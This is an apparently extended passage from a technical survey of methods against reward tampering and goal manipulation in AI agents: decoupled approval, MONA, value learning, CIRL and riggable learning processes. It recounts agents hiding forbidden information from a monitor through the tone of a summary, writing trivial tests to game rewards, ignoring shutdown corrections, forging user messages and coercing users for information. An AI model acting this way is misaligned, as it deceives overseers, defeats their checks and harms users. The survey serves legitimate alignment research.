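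Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at each time depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function in force at that time. Designers could break this assumption by accident, for example by adding a bonus for every step on which the agent runs the newest version of its reward function. The agent could then earn the bonus by installing versions of its own.

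### Letting the agent act only where its predictions agree

Planning with the current reward function works only if the agent already has a reasonable one. Everitt and Hutter propose *value reinforcement learning* for an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards. The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ that each candidate utility function $u$ is the true one, and treats every reward as evidence about which is right.

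This alone changes nothing, because an agent that receives a reward of 1 concludes that its current state is worth 1. The value of an action is therefore still the reward the agent expects to receive. In one of the paper's examples, a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. It would then conclude that losing is worth 1, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

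Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent makes two predictions about the reward in any state $s$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the state is really worth $r$, given what the agent believes about its goal. It may take an action $a$ only if

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

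so the two predictions must agree in every state that the action could lead to. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain that the sensor will report 1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. For the actions that pass, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation. Losing honestly is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral position. It can still learn about its goal, because an honest reward may surprise it, but it can't choose an action to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

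Designers don't have to list the forms of tampering, because the test uses the agent's own predictions. Everitt and Hutter tried it in a toy model with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the maximum reward was faked. Under most settings, an agent restricted by the test could choose only states where the reward was not faked.

The test may forbid much ordinary behaviour. Suppose a walk to the shop carries a one-in-a-million risk of breaking the reward sensor, and a broken sensor always reports 0. The predictions disagree in that one unlikely state, so the test forbids the trip. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether agreement on average would be enough. They also prove the result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Designers must supply predictions that agree whenever the sensor works, and how to do that reliably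 is another open question.

### Asking about a different action

A learning algorithm can also break the link between tampering and the feedback that would reinforce it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops *decoupled approval*, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. The supervisor considers long-term consequences when giving approval, so the agent doesn't add up later rewards.

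For example, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for fetching an apricot and 0 for tampering. Tampering adds 10 to the feedback on the same step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| What the agent asks about | Average feedback on fetching | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| An independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

If the agent asks for feedback on the action it takes, training reinforces tampering. If it instead draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, tampering raises the feedback on both actions by an average of 5, so fetching keeps its true lead of 1 over tampering.

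The same reasoning works for policy-gradient training in general. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

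The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by an equal decrease in others. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had tampered with the feedback.

This depends on the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues think that assumption is too strong for many real settings because of *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback only on questions about themselves. For instance, an agent might persuade the supervisor that tampering is a good idea. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only to the feedback on tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average feedback on tampering is $10p$, which exceeds the 1 for fetching once $p$ is above 0.1. Training would discourage tampering while it was rare but reinforce it once it was common. Uesato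 and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can work without the assumption if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

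| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval at all reduced tampering the most, but this comparison favours the approval agents. Their approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so they received much better guidance than the standard agent. The effect of decoupling is clearer, because both approval agents used the same network. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering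 rate presumably reflects accidents.

The detector's failure is relevant to Arbital's idea of training an agent with an extra signal that flags interference. The detector caught almost all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

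*REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the platform, acknowledges that the platform offers fewer ways to tamper than the real world. Its feedback blocks are also less involved in the agent's task than human supervisors would be, which makes tampering less likely. An agent can't persuade a block, so the platform doesn't test persuasion, perhaps the most worrying kind of self-aggrandizing action.

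Decoupled approval prevents learning from outcomes. The supervisor has to judge actions the agent never takes, including their long-term effects, and the theory assumes these judgements are accurate. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise.

### Cutting off the future

An objective can also be *path-specific*, meaning it counts only the effects of an action that travel along certain paths in the diagram. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed this in *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* (2022). Suppose an action puts an apricot on the plate, worth 1, and also edits the reward function, which adds 5. An objective that excludes the path through the reward function counts only the 1. The agent gives up any benefit that reaches it through the excluded path, even a harmless one, and the designers have to know which path to exclude.

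*MONA* describes a method that excludes everything after the current step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards the agent really receives later, so it can reinforce a harmless-looking first step that makes cheating possible afterwards. A MONA agent gets credit for the first step only if the overseer thinks it is a good one.

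A theorem in the paper uses the rule about directed paths to show that a MONA agent choosing action $a_i$ has an incentive to control the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It has no incentive to control any later state or reward, because none of them lies on a path to what it maximises. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards.

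In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the synthetic data, nationality always determined the rewarded decision, while cash flow pointed to the same decision 70% of the time. A decision received a reward of 1 if it matched the data and −1 if not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model learned to exceed this limit by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality gave almost no penalties. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application made little difference to its reward.

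In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already-sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate tests. In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, an ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in both blocks, while a MONA agent pushed in one. Training with MONA also taught an agent that had started out always blocking the camera to stop doing so.

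The protection disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, so nationality affected the decisions again.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises the tests and returns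 the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

### When the agent gains a new arrow

Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to reward tampering, however capable the agent becomes. This is true within a diagram, because even a perfect planner can't use a path that doesn't exist. But the diagram is the designers' claim about the world, and an agent that can act in more ways can make it false.

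The ability to rewrite its reward function doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to do so, since the diagrams already contain an arrow from the agent's action to the reward function. The danger comes from new arrows that lead out of the reward function. Suppose the apricot agent gains access to the computer that stores its reward function and runs its planner. Deleting part of the reward function would give the planner more memory, which would let it get an apricot onto the plate sooner. The current reward function scores this plan highly, so the agent now has a reason to damage its own goal. The reward function is no longer private, because its size affects what happens in the world.

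In this case, the agent that accepts correction is more dangerous. It plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later choices, so it accounts for the benefit of the extra memory but not the harm from a damaged goal. An agent that foresees changes would weigh the harm against the benefit, though it would also avoid the user.

Greater capability can undermine the other methods too. A more persuasive agent has more self-aggrandizing actions available, which weakens decoupled approval. MONA prevents only cheating that takes several steps, and a more capable agent may need only one. *MONA* therefore recommends making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it, but notes that this could severely restrict a strongly superhuman agent. Everitt and Hutter's test may be more robust, because it applies automatically to any new action whose effect on the sensor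 the agent can predict.

A diagram also describes an agent that maximises its utility node. Everitt and colleagues set aside the question of whether a trained network would do so. It may not, if Turner is right that training an agent with reward need not make it pursue reward.

Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. They argue that designers who know the assumptions can judge case by case how far each one holds and what follows if it fails. They add that the assumptions would have been easy to miss without careful causal modelling. Knowing them is better than just hoping the agent won't tamper, because an engineer can find out, for example, whether the reward function shares a computer with the planner, and move it if it does. But the engineer can check only the causal arrows that someone has thought of, and has to check them again whenever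 the agent becomes able to do something new. If the agent discovers new actions by itself, the engineer may not know that another check is due.

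## Treating the goal as a fact the agent can learn but not change

An agent that plans with its current reward function either resists correction or fails to prepare for it, because that function is its only standard. Designers could instead build an agent that treats its goal as an unknown fact, such as what the user wants, and treats answers, labels and corrections as evidence about that fact. Such an agent would have a reason to seek correction but none to forge an answer, because a forged answer doesn't change what the user wants.

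### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky described an early version of this idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), under the name *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its top-level goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which the book calls Friendliness. The hypotheses can be wrong or incomplete.

He contrasts this with an AI whose goals are correct by definition. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers try to delete one. The AI predicts that it will achieve all three goals if it stops them and only two if it doesn't, so it stops them. Intermediate plans, however, are open to evidence. An agent going to a particular shop to buy apricots drops that plan when it learns that the shop is closed. Yudkowsky wants top-level goals to be equally open.

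Whether this works depends on how the AI represents its goal. If it tries to satisfy whatever goal description it has stored, it can replace that description with one that is easier to satisfy. If it tries to achieve what the description currently specifies, it gains nothing by replacing the description, but it also resists improvements to it. If it tries to achieve the external thing that the description approximates, it can accept improvements and still has no reason to substitute an easier goal.

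Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in which the AI is 90% sure that some action is right. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and divides them up by what the programmer would say:

| | "It is right" | "It is wrong" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is right (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is wrong (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer says that the action is right, the AI's confidence that it is right rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer says that the action is wrong, the AI becomes 99.90% sure of that. Silence raises the AI's confidence that the action is right to 95.24%, because this programmer is more likely to comment on mistakes.

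The AI also has a reason to keep listening to the programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of meeting the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. Doubts about the description usually affect all plans equally, so they don't change the AI's choice. But they count against a plan that would cut the AI off from the programmers, because the AI could then no longer correct the description.

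But attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. Yudkowsky warns that unless designers define the system very carefully, its goals will probably become proxies for whatever signals adjust those probabilities. In one of his imagined dialogues, an AI concludes that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction and offers to rewire the programmer's brain.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea a mathematical form. LessWrong's *Value learning* page describes his agent as comparable to AIXI, but with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a reward. The agent gives each one a probability that depends on its history. In simplified notation, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

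$$V(a) = \sum_h P_1(h \mid a) \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete history, including the future. $P_1(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues as well as it can. $P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in the history.

The agent therefore scores each future by what it would know about its goal at the end of that future. Suppose the user wants either an apricot or a peach, with equal probability, and the right fruit is worth 1. Fetching an apricot immediately is worth 0.5. If the agent asks first and gets a reliable answer, it will know which fruit to fetch, so asking is worth 1. If it scored both plans with its current probabilities, each would be worth 0.5 and it would have no reason to ask.

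The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* acknowledges that judging actions by a future utility function may seem risky, but argues that wireheading in the traditional sense isn't possible because the update is an abstract process, not a physical one. No event in the world can alter $P_2$, since events only determine which history the agent feeds into it. This is correct, but it doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. If $P_2$ gives full weight to a written message, the agent can write "the user wants an empty plate" and expect to succeed without leaving the room.

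In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) uses the title phrase to mean an agent manipulating the process that selects its values. He reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but says this may be too restrictive because nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

### Learning from a person who knows the goal

Dewey's formula does not specify where the evidence about the goal comes from. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed in 2016, the evidence comes from a person. The person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robot as learning through imitation and teaching.

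The robot needs a rule that connects what the person does to what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues report that the 2016 paper suggests treating the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta\,Q_\theta(\text{action})}$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible reward function, $Q_\theta$ measures how good the action is for someone with that reward function, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the better action. If an apricot is worth 1 more than a peach to the user and $\beta$ is 2.2, the user picks the apricot about 90% of the time.

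Everitt and colleagues call the general approach *direct learning*. Their direct learner has no separate reward function for anyone to overwrite, at least in principle. It tries to maximise the intended reward function and uses the data $d$ that users provide to work out what it is. If $s$ stands for the states of the world and $a$ for the agent's own actions, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid s, d, a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(s, d \mid \theta, a)$$

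When the agent evaluates a plan, it has to account for what it would learn along the way, as Dewey's agent does. If it used only its current best guess, it would ignore future changes to its goal.

A direct learner can prepare for corrections. Suppose a diamond is in the agent's way, and the agent thinks that diamonds and rocks are equally likely to be the goal. Smashing the diamond would save time worth 0.1 but has a 50% chance of destroying something worth 1, so the agent goes around.

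The agent also has little reason to corrupt the user's data. In its causal diagram, every directed path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. Changing the data can therefore help the agent only by changing what it knows when it acts. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In their gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, and it would not learn from a source it considers untrustworthy.

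This conclusion depends on assumptions about the user's data that are similar to those behind planning with the current reward function. The data must affect the world only through the agent, carry no information about how the world will change, and have no effect on the rewards themselves.

### Steering what the agent learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines what it means for an agent to be unable to steer its own learning. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. The agent does not know which environment $\mu$ it is in, and starts with a prior $\xi$ over the possible environments.

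A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every $R$ and $h$

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The environment determines the goal, and the agent's history matters only as evidence of which environment it is in. A learning process with this property can be built through direct learning or by defining the goal as what would have been learned if the agent had behaved differently.

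*Unriggable* is a weaker property. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. A process is unriggable if, whatever partial history $h_m$ the agent has seen so far, the expectation

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent may still change its mind about the goal, but it can't choose actions that shift its expected conclusion. If it can, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian agent can't expect its evidence to move its beliefs about the environment in a particular direction.

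### One child, two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what it believes before asking.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
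|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the child's world, and asking either parent reveals it.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child expects a reward of 5.5 whichever parent it asks. But no rule can assign a career to the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to assign banking to it. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so the rule would have to assign medicine to the same world.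 The child's choice of parent therefore helps determine the goal, although it doesn't change the odds.

If the child knows both answers in advance, it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks the mother, because banking pays more.

The child follows the same procedure in all three cases, so designers can't tell from the procedure alone whether a process is riggable. They also have to know what the agent can predict. A child who overhears its parents talking may learn what each would say before it asks. Similarly, an agent that becomes better at predicting people may become able to steer a process it couldn't before.

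### What an agent will do to get an easier goal

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can invert the goal without changing which side it will play. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that inverts its goal only has to lose the game, which is much easier than winning.

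Suppose the agent wins 60% of games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose. Inverting the goal raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99. This changes which goal goes with which side of the board, but the definition of unriggable restricts only the average goal.

Riggable processes allow worse behaviour. Take the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking her is worse by the standard of either career:

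| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if banking is the goal | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if medicine is the goal | 0 | 1 |

The child accepts a sure loss under every goal it is considering to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never does this if it maximises the value of an unriggable process. Any riggable process can lead to this behaviour if the designers keep its structure but replace its reward functions with suitable others.

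### Why the two properties nearly coincide

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process gives the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Since an agent's expected reward depends only on these averages, both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

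Constructing the uninfluenceable process requires assigning a reward function to every environment so that, after each history, the average matches the original process's expected reward function. This is impossible if the original process is riggable, because its expected reward function depends on the agent's actions, and an uninfluenceable process's never does. An unriggable process doesn't have this problem, and there are usually more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the reward functions.

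For the child who considers all four pairs of answers equally likely, let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the reward functions for banking and medicine. One assignment that works is:

| World | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |
| The parents would disagree | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |

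If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third reward functions is $R_B$, as it should be. The other answers work out the same way.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the goals in the matching uninfluenceable process are ones the designers intended. Nobody intended a goal of one and a half times banking minus half of medicine, for example. The chess player also has a matching uninfluenceable process, but the goals in it depend on how the coin would have landed after the action the agent didn't take, and the agent still inverts its goal and loses on purpose. Designers therefore need an uninfluenceable process whose rule $\eta$ assigns the goals they intended.

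### The rule that data cannot supply

A direct learner gets its protection from the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that gives the probability of the user's data under each possible goal. The designers have to supply this likelihood because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent can't learn it from data within the model. The agent never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that function would give.

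Suppose a user says "diamonds" nine times out of ten. The user might want diamonds and report this correctly 90% of the time, or might want rocks and misreport it 90% of the time. Both explanations predict the same messages, so more messages won't show the agent which is true. Watching what the user does doesn't remove the problem, because the agent then has to assume a rule that connects behaviour to wants, such as Boltzmann rationality.

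In 2001, Yudkowsky noticed that a young AI's trust in its programmers is circular, since it trusts their statements because they told it that their statements are reliable. He doesn't object to this as long as the statements really are reliable. The AI can check some of them. If the programmers claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will probably take "99%" to mean 95%. But it has no comparable way to check what they tell it about the goal itself. If the AI has independent reasons to doubt the programmers, their assurances can't remove that doubt, because untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy.

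### A forged message

The rule has to cover the agent's own interference. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and that the user wants rocks. If the user, who is right 90% of the time, says "diamonds", the probability of diamonds rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the agent forged the message, the word "diamonds" was certain to appear whatever the user wanted, so the probability should stay at

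$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5$$

An agent whose rule doesn't account for forgery uses the first calculation both times. It moves to 90% even when it knows it wrote the message itself.

This error gives the agent a reason to forge messages. Suppose it has time to gather either diamonds or rocks. Diamonds are worth 10 if they are the goal, and rocks are worth 2 if they are the goal. If the agent asks the user and hears "diamonds", it gathers diamonds and expects 9. If it hears "rocks", it gathers rocks and expects 1.8. Asking is therefore worth 5.4 on average.

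| The agent's rule | Value of asking | Value of forging "diamonds" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes forgery | 5.4 | 5 | Asks |
| Omits forgery | 5.4 | 9 | Forges the message |

With the incomplete rule, the process is riggable, since forging moves the expected probability of diamonds from 50% to 90%.

A complete rule also covers interference by other people. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the message came from a stranger who always writes "diamonds", the probability of diamonds rises only to about 77%. The agent then has a reason to find out who sent the message.

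An agent can influence its data in ways that are harder to describe than forgery, such as asking leading questions, flattering the user, leaving out inconvenient facts or waiting until the user is tired. Everitt and colleagues note that a rule based on Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, because such data need not look like a rational person's choices. If the rule leaves out a method such as flattery, the agent has a reason to use it.

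The agent could learn part of the rule by measuring how leading questions change people's answers about things it can check, such as the colour of a car, and applying the result to answers about what they want. The designers would then only have to supply the assumption that people report their wants in roughly the way they report colours. This assumes less than a full rule would, but it may be wrong for wants that people form while answering. If the agent acquired a new way to influence people, it would also need to learn how that method affects their answers before relying on them.

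### Ignoring a correction

A wrong rule can also make an agent ignore a correction that it should accept. A direct learner doesn't learn from an update that it judges to be uninformative. This helps if the update is a mistake, but an agent with a misspecified likelihood may misjudge the update. Everitt and colleagues cite Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) for this danger.

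For example, suppose the agent considers only two goals, diamonds and rocks, but the user now wants it to leave everything where it is and shouts "stop". According to the agent's rule, a user says "stop" by mistake 1% of the time whether they want diamonds or rocks, so the agent learns nothing from the word and carries on.

The agent would respond very differently if the designers had included "leave everything alone" as a third possible goal. Suppose the agent initially gives this goal a probability of 1%, and a user who has it says "stop" 90% of the time. Hearing "stop" once then raises the goal's probability to about 48%. But the designers have to include the goal in advance, and they most need the agent to stop in the cases they forget to include.

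### Getting the truth by force

An agent with the right rule still has reason to seek information. Standard theorems show that learning about the world never has a negative expected value, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that learn about their own values. This is why a direct learner goes to the user for information. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate the user by force.

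In the example with diamonds and rocks, an answer that was always right would be worth 6 on average, compared with 5.4 for an ordinary one. The agent would therefore accept any loss below 0.6 to make the user's answer fully reliable. If its candidate goals concern only diamonds and rocks, hurting the user does not itself count as a loss. Because the agent wants a true answer, it has a reason to avoid pressure that would make the user say anything to end the interrogation. But this gives it no reason to avoid surveillance, drugs or threats that produce a true answer.

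Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from choosing which goal it will infer, but not from using unacceptable means to speed up its learning. Designers could require every candidate goal to include a large penalty for mistreating people. They would then have to specify that part of the goal themselves and get it right before the agent starts learning.

### Changing the process later

Designers who discover that their rule doesn't account for flattery will want to correct it. But Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". An agent that can influence those people can influence its own goal. If the designers instead treat their corrections as further evidence about the goal, the agent needs another rule to interpret them, and that rule may have gaps too.

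Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that even "asking a parent" requires defining "asking" and "parent", which may involve solving the general problem of how symbols get their meaning. They leave open whether some compromises are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its goal as a direct learner does but plans as though nobody will ever change the learning process. The agent has no reason to prevent such a change, so users who see the learning go wrong could replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function and accepts their later updates. But the agent also has no reason to point out a fault in the process. If it has become confident of the wrong goal, the users will have to discover this from its behaviour.

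## Fixing the goal by a past or counterfactual event

A direct learner needs a rule for every way it might distort the user's answers. Designers could avoid writing some of these rules by tying the goal to something the agent can't affect, such as an event that happened before it existed, the answer to a mathematical question, or what would have happened if it had never acted.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope that contains a reward function. They compare three instructions that designers might give a new agent:

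| The agent should maximise the reward that | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|
| the user wrote in the envelope an hour ago | No |
| the envelope will contain an hour from now | Yes, by writing its own note |
| the user would have written within the hour if nobody had switched the agent on | No |

An agent that waits for the next hour's note can choose its own goal, so that learning process is riggable. The note from an hour ago and the note the user would have written if nobody had switched the agent on are facts about the environment, so learning about them is uninfluenceable. The agent couldn't have written anything if it had never been switched on, so putting its own note in the envelope now gives it no evidence about what the user would have written.

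### Changing the note without changing the fact

An agent can't change what the user wrote on a note an hour ago, but it can still burn the note. Suppose the note says "apricot" or "peach" with equal probability, and the agent has time to fetch one fruit, worth 1 if it matches what the user wrote and 0 otherwise. Reading the note first is worth 1. Burning it unread is worth 0.5 on average, because the agent then has to guess. Forging a new note after burning the original doesn't raise that value, because the agent knows it wrote the new one itself and still has to guess.

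So the agent has a reason to protect the note until it has read it. After that, it no longer needs the note and might show its designers a forged one to stop them from interfering. Fixing the goal by a past event therefore doesn't guarantee that people can find out what the goal is.

The designers also have to make the goal refer to the right event. If the program defines the goal as "whatever the scanner reads from the paper in this envelope", the agent can swap the paper before the scan. This is the same mistake as giving the strawberry agent a goal about the button, because the goal refers to a later effect instead of the earlier event that caused it, which here is the writing of the paper.

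### A default policy

Armstrong and colleagues turn the third instruction into a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi$. For each possible environment $\mu$, they ask what the original learning process $\rho$ would have concluded if the agent had followed $\pi$ from start to finish:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

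Here $h$ is a complete history and $R$ is a possible reward function. The formula averages the original conclusions over the histories that the default policy would produce. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, not on the agent's real actions.

Take the child who adopts whichever career a parent names. If the default policy is to ask the mother, the right career is the one she would name, even if the child really asks the father. If the default is to toss a coin to decide whom to ask, and the parents would name different careers, each of those careers has a probability of 1/2.

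The method also removes the chess player's reason to lose on purpose. That agent could press a button to invert its goal before a coin toss decided which side it would play. If the default policy is to leave the goal alone, heads means that the agent plays white and should make white win, whether or not it presses the button.

### Three ways to go wrong in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small version of the career problem. The agent can go north to collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The standard agent gives each career a probability of 1/2 until it asks one of them, and the first answer it hears determines its career. The counterfactual agent's default policy is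 to go straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say.

They trained both agents with Q-learning, repeating each setup 1,000 times. The rewards below count the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
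| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
| The same career, either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent spends four extra turns going to hear an answer that is already certain. The visit is worthwhile by the agent's own standard because only a visit can change its goal from half banking to banking, but going straight to the money would be better for either career.

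When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent does better by its own standard if it never finds out. Without an answer, it still values the money at half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for one turn. With an answer, only the stethoscope would be worth collecting.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the father's only advantage is that he is closer. Going to him and then to the right object takes three turns instead of five, so the standard agent expects 5.2. But he disagrees with the mother half the time, and then the agent collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its actual average is therefore (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45.

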